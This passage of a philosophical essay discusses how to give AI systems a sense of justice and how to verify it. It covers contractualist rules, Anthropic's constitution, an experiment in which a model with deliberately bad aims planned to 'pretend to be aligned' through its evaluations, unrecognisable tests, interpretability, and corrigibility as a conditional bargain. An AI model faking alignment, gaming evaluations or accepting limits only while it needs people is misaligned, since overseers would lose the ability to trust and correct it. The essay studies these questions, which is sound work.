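Other proposals base the rules on what the people affected would agree to. Gabriel and Geoff Keeling argue that AI systems should follow principles that come out of a fair process. Sydney Levine and colleagues suggest that a system could estimate what reasonable parties would agree to, using shortcuts when a full calculation would take too long. In both cases, weak parties count because others must be able to justify the rules to them, so the rules need not favour whoever could hold out longest in bargaining.

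Agreement is hard to define for this purpose. If the agent did whatever most people approved of, 60 per cent of them could have it exploit the other 40, and if it waited for everyone to agree, it might never act. Contractualists avoid both results by asking what people *would* accept under fair conditions, but then somebody has to decide what those conditions are. Rawls faced this difficulty when he designed his original position to give the result he wanted.

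Some developers already describe the character they want their systems to have. Anthropic publishes what it calls a constitution for its Claude models. In it, the company asks the models to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, as soldiers and officials have sometimes refused, and for now not to undermine people's efforts to oversee and correct AI. Anthropic says it makes the second request partly because its training methods are imperfect and could give a model bad values without anyone noticing. Such a document describes a company's aims, and other evidence is needed to show whether the company has achieved them.

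That evidence is hard to get, because an agent without a sense of justice may have good reasons to imitate one. Salib and Goldstein describe an experiment in which Anthropic produced a version of Claude with bad aims. In its written reasoning, the model planned to "pretend to be aligned" until it had passed its evaluations. The experiment shows that a system can behave this way, but it is little evidence of how often one would, because the researchers gave the model bad aims on purpose.

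Suppose we are 90 per cent confident that a system is just, and that a just system passes a certain test 99 per cent of the time. If an impostor recognises the test and passes it 95 per cent of the time, a pass raises our confidence only to 90.4 per cent. If an impostor does not recognise the test and passes it only 20 per cent of the time, a pass raises our confidence to about 98 per cent. One test that impostors cannot recognise may therefore be better evidence of justice than a hundred recognisable ones.

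The most revealing test would be to let the system act without fear of punishment, as Glaucon's ring of invisibility lets its wearer do, and watch what it did. But if the system were too strong for anyone to resist, nobody could take that freedom away again.

Researchers might avoid this by looking inside the system. Rost distinguishes reasoning that we cannot follow because we lack the tools from reasoning that no human mind could follow even with perfect tools. Better methods can help only with the first kind, and he notes that current ones pick out individual features of a model's processing without explaining its decisions. But an investor can sometimes catch a fraud by finding a second set of accounts, even if he could never have understood the business. If dishonesty leaves similar traces in an AI system, people might detect it without being able to follow the rest of the system's reasoning.

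It would also help if the agent let people correct it when they found something wrong, which AI researchers call corrigibility. Rost considers several ways a system might accept limits it could overcome. It might value accepting them, but getting it to value the right thing was the original problem. Its design might make escape impossible, but nobody has shown how to do this for a system that capable. Or it might conclude that it needs people's trust to do its job well. That gives a system that works with people a real reason to accept limits, but only while it needs those people.

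Pettit would object even to rule by a perfectly just agent, because people would still depend on its good character, like the slave with a gentle master. Rost thinks no redesign of institutions could end this dependence while the gap in ability remained. A just agent might find Pettit's objection convincing and try to give people some real control over it, perhaps by accepting limits it could not later remove, and if it succeeded, it would no longer be irresistible.
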